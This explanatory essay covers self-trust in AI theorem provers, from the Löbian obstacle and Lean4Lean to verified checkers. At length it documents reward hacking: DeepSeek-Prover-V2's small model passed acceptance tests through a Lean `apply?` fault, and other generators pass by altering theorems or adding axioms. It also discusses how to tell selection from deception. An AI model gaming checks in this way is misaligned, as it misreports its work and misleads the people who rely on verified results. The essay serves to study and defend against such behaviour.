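This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern can repeat. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask more generally how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The agent cannot check each decision those versions will make, because it isn't intelligent enough to predict them.

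Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes endorsing one particular judgement made by another agent from affirming in advance that every judgement the other agent might make will be correct. Delegation requires the general affirmation, which is much harder to give.

Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle, each at some cost.

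The system S₁ is S₀ plus the axiom that S₀ is sound, S₂ is S₁ plus the axiom that S₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉. But each generation reasons in a weaker system than the last, so after ten generations the agent uses S₀ and cannot approve another.

*A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, studies agents that all use the same system and look for proofs in a fixed order. In some arrangements, they can use Löb's theorem to justify continuing, but this fails when they consider certain alternatives. The post concludes that such cycles do not seem to be a robust foundation.

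One can also restore trust by giving the agents some form of the missing principle. The strongest versions are inconsistent, and weaker versions can lead to what Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent must press a button on some day, and any day will do. It waits because it reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

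*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) uses a weaker logic of belief, in which agents do not always know whether they know something. This logic has no counterpart of fact (c), so the derivation above stops at line 4. The model may suit agents with imperfect information about the world, but it does not help with a proof system such as Lean's, for which fact (c) is a theorem.

The obstacle concerns agents that must *prove* their actions acceptable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

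Weaver also suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The systems that train on Lean proofs already have this kind of restriction, because training changes the generator's weights but not the kernel.

### Three meanings of "self-trust"

People use "self-trust" for at least two other things, and Löb's theorem applies to neither.

In *self-checking*, a model writes an argument, rereads it and, if it finds no mistake, relies on it without an outside check. How well this works can be measured, and depends on how often the model misses errors. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, note recent findings that language models detect only a limited share of the errors in their own reasoning. They prove that self-checking still guarantees an improvement if the rate of checking errors stays within suitable bounds.

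People can also trust a model because its training data passed a check, but this is weaker evidence of the model's reliability than it seems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained on proofs that Lean had accepted, yet it could solve some miniF2F problems only when allowed thousands of attempts, most of which failed. There is even less reason to trust the informal reasoning that accompanied those proofs, since Lean had checked only the formal part. A user who believes such a model's answer in ordinary language, without a Lean proof, is trusting the model itself.

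Unlike both of these, self-trust in the strict sense is a general claim about a proof system. The claim must appear somewhere as a premise, an axiom or a theorem, so whether training is self-trust depends on whether some step uses it.

### Why the training loop does not use the principle

Let K(P, π) be the acceptance test's verdict on a proposed proof π of a statement P, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Let p(π | P) be the probability that the generator writes π when it receives P. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights in proportion to

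K(P, π) · ∇ log p(π | P).

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to the weights raises log p fastest. After an accepted proof, the weights therefore move to make similar proofs more likely. After a rejected proof, the formula gives 0 and the weights do not change. Practical systems add refinements, such as comparing each reward with the average for the same problem, but these do not affect the argument.

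1. *The reward is an external verdict on one proof at a time.* K receives a particular statement and a particular proof. It never has to decide whether the generator is reliable in general. In Weaver's terms, it endorses single judgements and affirms nothing about future ones. "External" here means that the verdict does not depend on the generator's weights, and that a submission cannot tamper with the test. An acceptance test that lets a submitted file interfere with the check fails this premise.

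2. *No step asserts that the proof system is sound.* The formula uses the number K(P, π) and does not use "P is true" as a premise for anything. Nor does it add "whatever Lean accepts is true" to Lean's axioms. A language model may well write that sentence in its informal reasoning, but the kernel would not let a proof rely on it.

3. *The same kernel checks the updated generator.* A record of past successes earns no exemption. The ten-thousandth proof goes through the same check as the first. When developers move to a new version of Lean the kernel may change, but then it is the developers who change it.

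4. *So accepted theorems depend on the generator only through which proofs it proposes.* The statements that can pass are those for which some π gives K(P, π) = 1. The generator's weights do not appear in that description. Training affects which of these statements the generator manages to prove, and how quickly, but it cannot add a statement to the set.

Training a generator on accepted proofs does not make the acceptance test depend on the generator's reliability. If a trained generator and a program typing random characters submitted the same text for the same statement, the test would return the same verdict on both.

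The dam program needed a guarantee beforehand because its successor would act without anyone checking its proofs. A new generator needs no such guarantee, since it supplies a proof with each claim. If it is worse than the old one, more of its attempts fail, which wastes computing time.

Stored lemmas fit the same pattern. When an agent such as Seed-Prover 1.5 reuses a lemma it proved earlier, the justification is the lemma's own proof, which anyone can check again, rather than the judgment of an earlier version of the agent.

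### Who assumes that accepted proofs are true

A critic can reply that the whole training loop still depends on the principle "if Lean accepts P, then P is true", even if nobody writes it down. On this view, developers reward accepted proofs because they take acceptance to imply truth. Otherwise they would have no reason to think that the model was learning mathematics.

The critic is right that somebody assumes accepted proofs are correct. The people who build the system and use its results make that assumption. Chen and Jiang, for example, write that the kernel verifies correctness "in an indisputable manner" and speak of the "absolute reliability" of formal verification. The generator doesn't make the assumption, because its weights change in the same way whatever acceptance means. If developers rewarded proofs with an even number of characters, the generator would learn to write those.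 The kernel doesn't make it either, since it compares types and contains no claim about its own soundness.

Training on accepted proofs isn't self-trust, although an accepted proof deserves belief only under certain conditions. Löb's theorem prevents Lean from proving the reflection principle for Lean, but a person can still believe the principle on other grounds, such as a mathematical argument in a different system, agreement between separately written checkers, or a long record of use without a contradiction. These grounds vary in strength, and people can revise their confidence when a bug turns up.

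The objection is partly right, because training can multiply the acceptance test's errors. If the test accepts an invalid proof, the generator learns from the reward and may then produce many more. Training therefore makes the test's correctness more important, but it does not make the generator part of the trusted base.

### Cases where a model does the judging

Test-time training looks closer to self-trust than ordinary training does. When AlphaProof spends days practising on variants of a single contest problem, it learns from its own proofs in order to solve that problem. But the kernel still checks the final proof, which cannot cite success on the variants as evidence. If AlphaProof instead treated the original problem as solved because it had proved a thousand similar ones, it would be relying on an inductive argument, and a poor one if the original had a difficulty that the variants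 lacked.

Systems that use learned judges do rely on a model's verdict. Developers who translate informal problems into Lean by machine may ask a language model whether each formal statement matches its original, and discard those that fail. Suppose 10 per cent of the translations are wrong, and the judge passes 95 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of wrong statements then falls to about 3.4 per cent. But if the same model translates and judges, it may misread a problem the same way both times and pass 95 per cent of the wrong statements too, which would leave the share at 10 per cent.

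Relying on the judge is self-checking. The judge's mistakes do little harm in a training set, but if it approves the statement of a theorem that someone wants to announce, it becomes part of the trusted base for that announcement.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and does not use a formal checker. DeepSeek trained a second model, the *verifier*, to read a proof, list its flaws and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek first trained the verifier on proofs graded by human experts, and also trained it with a check on whether the flaws it listed were real. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training the proof generator. As the generator improved, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on difficult new proofs and used the combined verdicts to train the verifier further.

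Two premises of the argument fail here. The verdict depends on the weights of a learned model, and the verifier that scores later generators differs from the one that scored earlier ones. Training now changes which statements can pass, so the verifier belongs to the trusted base. Even a low error rate will let some flawed proofs through over thousands of attempts. Running the verifier repeatedly removes random errors, but not errors it makes every time. Rewarding a generator for high scores pushes it toward proofs that exploit those repeated errors.

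Even so, DeepSeekMath-V2 is not an example of self-trust in the exact sense. Its verifier is not a formal system, and nobody claims to have proved that it is right whenever it accepts. People can estimate how often it errs by grading a sample of its verdicts themselves. The verifier is less reliable than Lean's proof checker, but it reads the problem as people wrote it, which avoids the risk of mistranslating the problem into a formal statement.

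### Procedures proved correct inside Lean

Lean users sometimes prove that a program gives right answers and then use those answers in proofs. Here is a small example:

```
def evenTest (n : Nat) : Bool := n % 2 == 0

theorem evenTest_sound (n : Nat) (h : evenTest n = true) :
    ∃ k, n = 2 * k := by
  simp [evenTest] at h
  exact ⟨n / 2, by omega⟩

theorem even_1000 : ∃ k, 1000 = 2 * k :=
  evenTest_sound 1000 rfl
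```

The function `evenTest` returns true or false. The theorem `evenTest_sound` establishes that whenever the function returns true, its input is twice some number. The last theorem applies this result to prove that 1000 is even, and `rfl` makes the kernel run `evenTest` on 1000 and confirm that it returns true. Serious uses of the technique replace `evenTest` with a procedure that decides a large class of equations or logical formulas.

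This technique is called *proof by reflection*, and the theorem `evenTest_sound` does resemble the reflection principle, since it establishes that any statement the procedure accepts is true. Löb's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the procedure is much weaker than Lean. The procedure handles one kind of statement, and Lean can prove it sound just as ZFC can prove Peano arithmetic sound. Löb's theorem would apply if the procedure were a checker for all of Lean's logic and someone tried to prove in Lean that every statement it accepts is true.

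The procedure does not enlarge the trusted base either, because the kernel has checked the proof that it is correct and also carries out the computation. That can be slow. Carneiro (2025) observes in *Lean4Lean* that such proofs are comparatively rare in Lean, partly because the kernel does not evaluate them very efficiently. Lean can instead compile the procedure and run it as an ordinary program, which is faster but requires trusting the compiler as well.

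### What Lean can prove about its own checker

Lean4Lean, described in Carneiro's paper, is a checker for Lean written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and its dependencies, which took about 59 minutes on a laptop processor, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel, written in C++. It can also check its own source code. Since Lean is a language for proofs as well as programs, Carneiro can use it to state and prove theorems about the checker.

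To do this, Carneiro first defines Lean's type theory as a mathematical object inside Lean, with expressions, contexts and rules for when an expression has a given type. This gives Lean a version of the operator □, since "P is provable" becomes "some expression has type P according to these rules". Carneiro then aims to show that the checker follows the rules, meaning that if it reports that an expression has a certain type, the rules assign it that type.

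Carneiro has proved, with some qualifications, that the main body of the checker meets its specifications. Its core consists of many functions that call one another. The proofs cover the four that connect the rest: one compares two expressions, two simplify expressions, and one works out an expression's type. The proofs do not yet cover *inductive types*, Lean's general method for defining things such as numbers and lists, or adding a new declaration to the environment. Carneiro calls the second omission the most significant, because a kernel has to add declarations to be usable. The proofs also rely on an assumption about one low-level function that Carneiro acknowledges is unsound, although the cases that contradict it cannot arise when the program runs.

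The proofs also depend on *unique typing*, the property that if an expression has two types, those types are definitionally equal. Carneiro published a proof in his 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, but later found an error in one of the technical lemmas while formalizing the theory. The proof sorted typing derivations into levels and needed a substitution to stay at the higher of two levels, but the levels can add up. Carneiro still believes that unique typing holds, but now lists it as a conjecture. The thesis's argument for Lean's consistency does not need it.

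If all these gaps were closed, Lean4Lean would accept only what Lean's rules allow, but this would leave open whether those rules allow a proof of 0 = 1. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean cannot prove that they don't, unless Lean is inconsistent. Carneiro expects that Lean cannot prove that the checker always finishes either, for much the same reason, since such proofs generally need assumptions about as strong as the system itself. Some checks would run forever, so Lean4Lean gives up after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, which is enough for all of Mathlib.

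Carneiro's thesis showed that Lean is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds, for every number n, the assumption that n *inaccessible cardinals* exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Lean needs something comparable because it arranges its types in an endless sequence of levels, or universes, each containing the ones before. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that even one inaccessible cardinal exists, though set theorists have studied them for about a century without finding a contradiction.

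The thesis dealt with Lean 3, and its proof does not carry over directly to Lean 4, which changed the theory in two significant respects. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Carneiro plans to formalize the conditional proof in Lean. Gödel's theorem allows this because the conclusion has the form "if this assumption holds, then Lean is consistent", and Lean does not have to prove the assumption.

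| Claim | Could Lean prove it? | Position in Carneiro's 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| The core of Lean4Lean follows Lean's typing rules | Yes | Proved, subject to unique typing and other gaps |
| The complete checker follows the rules | Yes, if the conjectures hold | Unfinished, notably for inductive types and new declarations |
| Lean's rules are consistent, given the large cardinals | Yes | Proof on paper for Lean 3; formalization planned |
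| Lean's rules are consistent, with no further assumption | Not if they are consistent | Ruled out by Gödel's second theorem |

Even the claims that Lean can prove involve some circularity. If the official kernel has a bug, it might accept a faulty proof that Lean4Lean is correct. But this would happen by accident only if the proof contained a mistake that the bug lets through. An honest attempt at verification is much more likely to get stuck where the program is wrong, and Carneiro's work has already exposed one bug in the official kernel this way. This argument is weaker when an untrusted generator writes the correctness proof, because a search over many attempts may come across the bug. In that case, a checker written separately from the official kernel should also check the proof.

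Similar projects exist for other proof assistants. The most similar is MetaRocq, which verifies a checker for Rocq in Rocq. MetaRocq's theory is more complete than Lean4Lean's, but its checker cannot yet handle Rocq's standard library.

### A system that replaces its own kernel

A hypothetical future system could rewrite its kernel as well as its generator if it first proved the replacement sound. No current training loop works like this. The idea resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the change worthwhile. Löb's theorem could block the soundness proof, depending on what "sound" means.

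A system could be required to prove that everything a new kernel accepts is true before adopting it. If the new kernel accepts at least as much as the old one, the old system would be proving its own soundness, which Löb's theorem rules out. Only a weaker kernel could qualify, so a system that kept replacing its kernel this way would get weaker each time, like the chain of agents that starts from S₁₀.

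It could also mean that the new kernel accepts only theorems that the old one could have proved in principle. The system would supply a method for converting proofs and prove that, whenever the new kernel accepts π as a proof of P, the old kernel accepts the converted π as a proof of P. This claim compares two programs and does not mention truth, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. The result is dependable even if the old system is unsound, as long as it is consistent. If the claim were false, it would fail for some particular π, and the old system could work through that case and refute the claim. A consistent system could not also prove it. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis completed in 2009, uses this idea. It starts with a very simple proof checker and moves to more powerful ones after proving that they accept only what the simple one could have proved.

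This condition suits a faster kernel. It cannot justify a kernel with a new axiom that lets it prove more than the old one, because the comparison between the two kernels would be false. People would still have to decide whether to believe the axiom.

The comparison also assumes that the old kernel checked the proof correctly. A bug in the old kernel could let a generator install a replacement that accepts false theorems, and the new kernel would then approve whatever came after it. The obvious precaution is to keep the old kernel. This doesn't fix its bug, but it lets anyone who doubts a later theorem convert the proof back and check it with both the old kernel and an independently written checker for the same rules.

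## How training can reward proofs that pass without being valid

The reward in these training loops comes from the acceptance test, not directly from the kernel. The test starts Lean, sends it a file and reads the output. If the test gives a reward whenever Lean prints no error and no warning about `sorry`, a file that keeps Lean from printing anything gets the same reward as a valid proof.

Training can multiply the test's errors even if nobody looks for a gap in the test. The generator writes thousands of varied proofs, a few invalid ones happen to pass, and the reward favours whatever passed. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

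### The `apply?` fault

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The first version of its paper included two sample proofs of Putnam problems by the 7-billion-parameter model. On 1 May 2025, Wang Jingting pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, that both proofs used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial without it.

`apply?` helps people who are still working on a proof. It searches the library for lemmas that might help with the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with the same kind of placeholder as `sorry`. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper about a proof-search tool, explains that a finished proof therefore must not depend on `apply?`. The placeholder is normally harmless because Lean warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

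In older versions of Lean, the warning could disappear. After reporting an error, Lean often puts a special placeholder where the faulty piece was and suppresses further messages that the placeholder would cause, so that users don't get a long list of messages about a single mistake. Thomas Zhu, who investigated the problem in the thread, found that in versions up to 4.12.0 `apply?` inserted this placeholder even though Lean had reported no error. If the proof also contained a certain mismatch between type levels, Lean suppressed the message about that too and left the theorem out of its environment. The file then compiled without errors or warnings, even though the kernel had never checked a complete proof.

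DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0. Huajian Xin, one of the paper's authors, wrote in the thread that the previous model's checker relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new model's checker should work the same way. Such a checker counts a missing warning as a success.

Suppressing the messages could hide more than one gap in a proof. Pietro Monticone found that one of the two sample proofs would not have compiled even with an ordinary `sorry` in place of `apply?`, because the steps around it were also wrong.

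Others nearly repeated DeepSeek's mistake. A few hours after Wang's message, Auguste Poiroux ran all the released miniF2F proofs through Lean 4.9.0 and reported no issues, because his tool, like DeepSeek's, looked for Lean's messages. Monticone then pointed to an `apply?` in one of the proofs, that of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

### How many proofs were affected, and what DeepSeek corrected

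*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) reports at least three affected proofs, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the same count in its audit of five Lean benchmarks.

Both PutnamBench proofs came from the 7-billion-parameter model, whose results Ren and colleagues had first presented as a discovery. The model wrote its proofs without any informal reasoning beforehand and solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had not, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller model often used Mathlib's functions for cardinal numbers, which the larger model's proofs did not, and they took this for a useful technique. Zhu found that one of these functions introduced the type-level mismatch that made the errors disappear.

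With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model solved 23 problems without informal reasoning and 11 with it. The large model solved 16 without it and 49 with it. These scores alone were reason to examine the small model more closely, since it did about twice as well without reasoning, while reasoning roughly tripled the large model's score.

It is less clear which model wrote the faulty miniF2F proof. The paper suggests that the proof dates from training, when DeepSeek-V3 wrote outlines and a 7-billion-parameter model filled the gaps. DeepSeek collected most of the results in the large model's table this way and used the large model only on the problems that remained. It credited none of the 18 problems in the affected category to that last step. A forum member who goes by GasStationManager thought the large model wrote the proof, because DeepSeek later lowered a figure in the table. Since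 DeepSeek added accepted proofs from the training stage to its training data, the invalid proof may well have become a training example.

The `apply?` problem had little effect on the main results. Forum members rechecked all 439 released miniF2F proofs and found only the `apply?` proof invalid, though another needed about 18 gigabytes of memory to check. The invalid proof was in the validation half of the benchmark, so the reported 88.9 per cent on the test half did not change. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the large model's 49 proofs with GasStationManager's SafeVerify tool, and all passed. He still lowered the total to 47 because two of the formal statements were much easier than the problems they were meant to express.

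DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. According to the forum thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the small model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, and states that the large model's outputs do not show this behaviour. DeepSeek also removed the invalid proof from its miniF2F files. Other teams had to account for the problem in their comparisons. *Prover Agent* (2025) uses the revised DeepSeek figures and reports a new run of another model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, to get a reliable baseline.

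### Which checks catch a missing theorem

Rute went through the checks that DeepSeek could have run. Building the project would have shown nothing wrong. The Lean developers' tool for rechecking saved theorems with the kernel would also have missed the fault on its own, because the theorem had not been saved. Asking Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem would have exposed the fault, because Lean would have returned an error saying that no theorem of that name exists instead of a list.

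SafeVerify and an autograder that Rob Lewis wrote for student homework are more direct. Both start from a reference copy of the statement and look for the theorem in the submission, and both rejected the miniF2F proof because the theorem was missing.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for untrusted proofs, does not address the `apply?` fault because the fault operated below the level of tactics. This seems to be a mistake. The fault was in the messages and in the step that adds a theorem to the environment, before the kernel's check. Comparator requires the theorem to be present, to match the trusted copy, and to have a proof that the kernel accepts. A missing theorem fails the first requirement. The evidence is indirect, because people ran SafeVerify and the autograder on the faulty proof rather than Comparator, but those tools look for the theorem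 in much the same way as Comparator does. Comparator can only refuse the result, and cannot repair an old version of Lean.

The audit also gives 4.20.0 as the version that fixed the fault, but in the forum's tests it appeared only in 4.12.0 and earlier. The audit may have merged two faults. While investigating the first, Zhu found another in version 4.19.0, where the command that lists a theorem's axioms could fail to report an unfinished proof. Compiling the file exposes only this second fault, because Lean prints an error for it, while listing the axioms exposes only the first, so an acceptance test that relied on one of these checks would have missed a fault.

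Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available verification in the training loop, as does GasStationManager. Strict checks take computing time on every sample, but a team that finds a gap in a weaker check after training has already paid to train a generator that learned to exploit it.

### Altered theorems and added axioms

A generator can also pass by proving something other than what the developers asked for. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes a 560-billion-parameter open model and the checks that the team added against reward hacking. The paper gives several kinds of invalid submission that these checks look for:

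- the submission changes the theorem, so that its meaning no longer matches the original formal statement;
- the conditions of the theorem differ from the ones the team specified;
- the model adds an axiom of its own, or one that nobody has verified;
- the submission changes the context in which Lean compiles the theorem.

The earlier theorem was that the square of every odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. If a submission adds the assumption n = 1, it only has to prove that 1 leaves remainder 1. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem proved is a different one. Running the kernel again does not help, because this proof establishes a real theorem, whereas the `apply?` fault produced none.

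Meituan uses two verifiers. The first compiles the submission and reports a pass, a failure or a leftover `sorry`. The second parses the original statement and the submission into syntax trees and checks that they match. The team keeps a proof for training data only if it passes both.

Comparing syntax trees reliably exposes an added assumption. It is less reliable at exposing a redefined symbol, unless the verifier also compares or forbids the lines that redefine it. SafeVerify avoids this problem by comparing the expanded statements. When a forum member submitted a file that redefined the square root, SafeVerify reported that its theorem did not have the required type.

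LongCat-Flash-Prover scored 97.1 per cent on the miniF2F test set with 72 attempts per problem, and 41.5 per cent on PutnamBench with at most 220. These scores do not isolate the effect of the checks. For a fixed set of proofs, a stricter check can lower the score but can't raise it. Using stricter checks throughout training could raise the score, because the model is no longer rewarded for altered theorems and has to learn to prove the original ones.

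### A tree search with the compiler as its reward

Search can favour invalid proofs that pass even if the generator's weights don't change. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026) studies *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores a branching set of attempts and spends more effort on the branches that have done well. The search uses the compiler's verdict as its reward, so it treats an invalid proof that compiles as a success.

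The paper works through one such proof, which DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B wrote for a 1997 Putnam problem. In the main step of an induction, the proof tries ordinary tactics first and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. The word `sorry` does not appear in the source, and the proof passed the `sorry` scan of the Kimina server, a program that runs Lean for provers. In 2025 the same server had flagged one of DeepSeek's sample proofs as incomplete. The Lean version may explain the difference, since the 2026 paper attributes its case to the fault in Lean 4.9.0.

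The paper's audit first lists the theorem's axioms, which in this case included the one that Lean uses to record a `sorry`. It then removes the suspicious branch and recompiles the file, which in this case no longer compiled. This failure shows that the proof's acceptance depended on the gap, whereas an `apply?` in a branch that Lean never needs would be harmless.

This case is good evidence that scanning for the word `sorry` is too weak a check. We can't infer much from it about how often generators produce such proofs, because it is a single example from a model already known for this behaviour, on a version of Lean with a known fault. The audit also doesn't show that the model was incapable of a valid proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* is suitably cautious in classifying the case as a "potential exploit".

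### Why hard problems attract invalid passes

A small gap in the acceptance test can be almost harmless for one set of problems and ruinous for another. For a given statement, let p be the probability that a sample is a valid proof, and q the probability that it is invalid but passes anyway. Out of N samples, about pN are valid passes and qN are invalid ones. The invalid share of everything accepted is therefore

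q / (p + q).

The number of samples cancels out. Here are the results for q = 0.1 per cent, or one invalid pass in a thousand samples:

| Chance p of a valid proof per sample | Invalid share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |
| 0 (the statement is false) | 100% |

The acceptance test is equally good in every row. Only the difficulty of the problem changes.

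If q is 0.1 per cent, about 8 of the 8,192 proofs in each round of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would pass without being valid. On problems where p is 20 per cent, about 1,640 proofs would be valid, so the invalid ones would have little influence on the model's weights. On problems where p is 0.01 per cent, only about one proof per round would be valid, and most of the reward would go to invalid proofs.

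DeepSeek partly avoided this danger in its reinforcement learning by choosing problems that the model could already solve some of the time. The earlier rounds of collecting proofs were more exposed to it because they covered only unsolved problems. These tend to have the smallest p, so a larger share of the newly accepted proofs will be invalid. Training the generator on these proofs then raises q, and can raise it for easy problems too if the same trick works there.

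DeepSeek's results fit this pattern, although they count solved problems rather than samples. On miniF2F, 1 of 439 released proofs was invalid, or 0.2 per cent. On the harder PutnamBench, at least 2 of the 23 solutions claimed for the small model without informal reasoning were invalid, or 9 per cent. The share would be 57 per cent if all 13 of its surprising extra solutions relied on the fault.

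For an open problem, nobody knows p, which may be tiny and is zero if the statement is false. A generator that keeps trying will eventually get an invalid proof through. With q = 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one invalid pass in N attempts is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 3 per cent for 32 attempts, 64 per cent for 1,024 and 99.97 per cent for 8,192. These are ordinary numbers of attempts for benchmark runs. An acceptance test good enough to rank models on a benchmark may therefore be far too weak to support a claim that a model has settled an open problem.

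When p is 0.01 per cent, q must be about one in a million to bring the invalid share down to 1 per cent. A stricter second test can achieve this if it catches 999 of every 1,000 invalid proofs that pass the first. It also takes little compute, because it runs only on the few proofs that the first test accepted. Running the first test again doesn't help, because it will give the same result on the same file.

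Developers can estimate q by giving the generator statements they know to be false. Any proof that passes is then invalid. If none of n attempts passes, q is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so supporting a figure of one in a million takes about three million attempts. The estimate applies only to the statements and generator tested, and further training can change q. For an important result, examining the proof itself is easier than estimating how often the test is wrong.

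### Deception or selection

People on the forum disagreed about how to describe the small model's behaviour. Zhu at first thought the suspicious features of the proofs had come together by coincidence. When he saw that the model used the cardinal-number functions where the problem gave no reason for them, he concluded that it had discovered and exploited the fault. GasStationManager called this standard behaviour for any model trained by reinforcement learning, because the model is rewarded for these proofs as if they were correct.

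Both can be right, since "exploit" can refer to an effect or to a purpose. Selection needs only variation and a reward. If a model by chance writes a proof containing both `apply?` and the mismatch, and the proof passes the test, training makes that combination more frequent. Deception requires the model to distinguish in some way between a valid proof and one that merely passes, and to submit the second so that somebody will believe it is valid.

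Developers could establish whether the reward is responsible by training two copies of the same model, one with the faulty test and one with a repaired test. If `apply?` became more common only in the first, the faulty reward would be the cause. The published evidence is weaker. DeepSeek tested the previous model in the same environment, and Xin did not see `apply?` in its proofs, but the two models differ in many other ways.

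That experiment would not rule out deception, because training could also select a deceptive model. To test for deception, developers should keep the weights fixed and change the prompt, for example by saying that a strict checker will examine the proof, or by asking in a separate conversation whether the proof is complete. A model that merely repeats a rewarded pattern should keep writing `apply?` under a newer version of Lean, where the trick no longer works. A model would be much more worrying if it used the trick only when it expected a weak check, correctly identified the gap when asked, and still presented the proof as finished.

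A model's written reasoning can also help, but the small model solved its suspicious Putnam problems in the mode that writes no reasoning before the proof, so there is little to inspect. Selection explains the fallback in the tree-search example as well as intent does, though the fallback may look deliberate because the proof tries legitimate tactics before `apply?`. A proof that tries several tactics in turn passes more often than one that tries a single tactic, and adding `apply?` at the end raises the pass rate further.

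Selection alone can explain every case described here, and no published evidence points to an intention to deceive. Coding agents may be harder to judge, because they can read the acceptance test, run it and change files in response to the results. Developers should keep these agents' commands and edits along with the finished proof, because they can show that an agent looked up how the test works and then edited a definition to pass it, which the proof file alone would not show.

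## Axioms, unfinished proofs and compiled computation

A proof can pass an acceptance test that runs the kernel on the intended theorem and still depend on something nobody has proved. The kernel checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms its proof uses, but it takes the axioms as given. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from earlier theorems. Three standard axioms may appear on that list, and any other axiom needs an explanation.

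### The three standard axioms

*Propositional extensionality*, which Lean calls `propext`, is the axiom that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. For example, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" imply each other, so a proof may replace one with the other anywhere in a longer statement. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* relates this to set theory, where one can picture every false proposition as the empty set and every true one as the same one-element set, so equivalent propositions are the same set.

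*Quotient soundness*, or `Quot.sound`, is used to treat different objects as the same. For example, someone who works with remainders after division by 7 wants 4 and 11 to count as one object. Lean has a built-in construction that takes a type and a relation and forms a new type of classes. The rules of this construction would hold even if the new type were just a copy of the old one, so they don't force 4 and 11 into the same class. The axiom makes the classes of related elements equal.

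Quotient soundness also implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, a principle called *function extensionality*. For example, the function that sends x to x and the function that sends x to 0 + x are different programs with the same outputs. To prove them equal, one groups functions into classes by the relation "agrees on every input". The axiom makes the classes of these two functions equal. Each class determines a single function, since all its members give the same outputs, so the two functions are equal.

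*Choice* (`Classical.choice`) takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so a proof that an element exists carries no usable information about which element it is. The axiom supplies an element without a method for finding it, and Lean can't compile a definition that uses the axiom to produce data.

Together the three axioms imply the *law of the excluded middle*, which says that every proposition p is either true or false. To prove this result, known as Diaconescu's theorem, let U contain every proposition x for which "x = True, or p" holds, and let V contain every x for which "x = False, or p" holds. U contains True and V contains False, so the axiom of choice gives an element u of U and an element v of V.

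1. Either p holds, or u is True and v is False, in which case u and v differ.
2. If p holds, every proposition belongs to both U and V. The two collections are then equal by function and propositional extensionality, so choice picks the same element from each, and u = v.
3. So if u and v differ, p is false. Otherwise, by step 1, p is true.

Mathematicians accept these axioms because they use them routinely in ordinary mathematics, often without comment. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of an earlier edition of the manual, describes the three as known to be consistent. That is true relative to set theory with the large cardinals described earlier, which Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean 3 assumes. Constructive mathematicians reject choice in this form because they want a proof of existence to contain a method for finding the object. They can use the printed list to see which theorems depend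 on choice.

### Gaps and added axioms

People use `sorry` to compile a proof before they have finished it, as DeepSeek did with its outlines. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which provides an element of any type and therefore a proof of any proposition. Lean also uses this axiom when an error prevents it from completing a proof.

Lean warns about a theorem whose proof contains `sorry`, but not about later theorems that cite it. If lemma A contains a `sorry` and theorem B uses A, the editor marks B as proved, because B does follow from A. Printing the axioms of B shows `sorryAx`, but not that it comes from A. To find the source, one can look for the warning or print the axioms of the lemmas that B uses.

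Any Lean file can also declare a new axiom. This lets people explore what follows from an idea before they try to prove it, or adopt a principle that Lean's logic can't derive. The axiom becomes part of the trusted base of every theorem that uses it. Lean can't check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others, so a person has to judge that.

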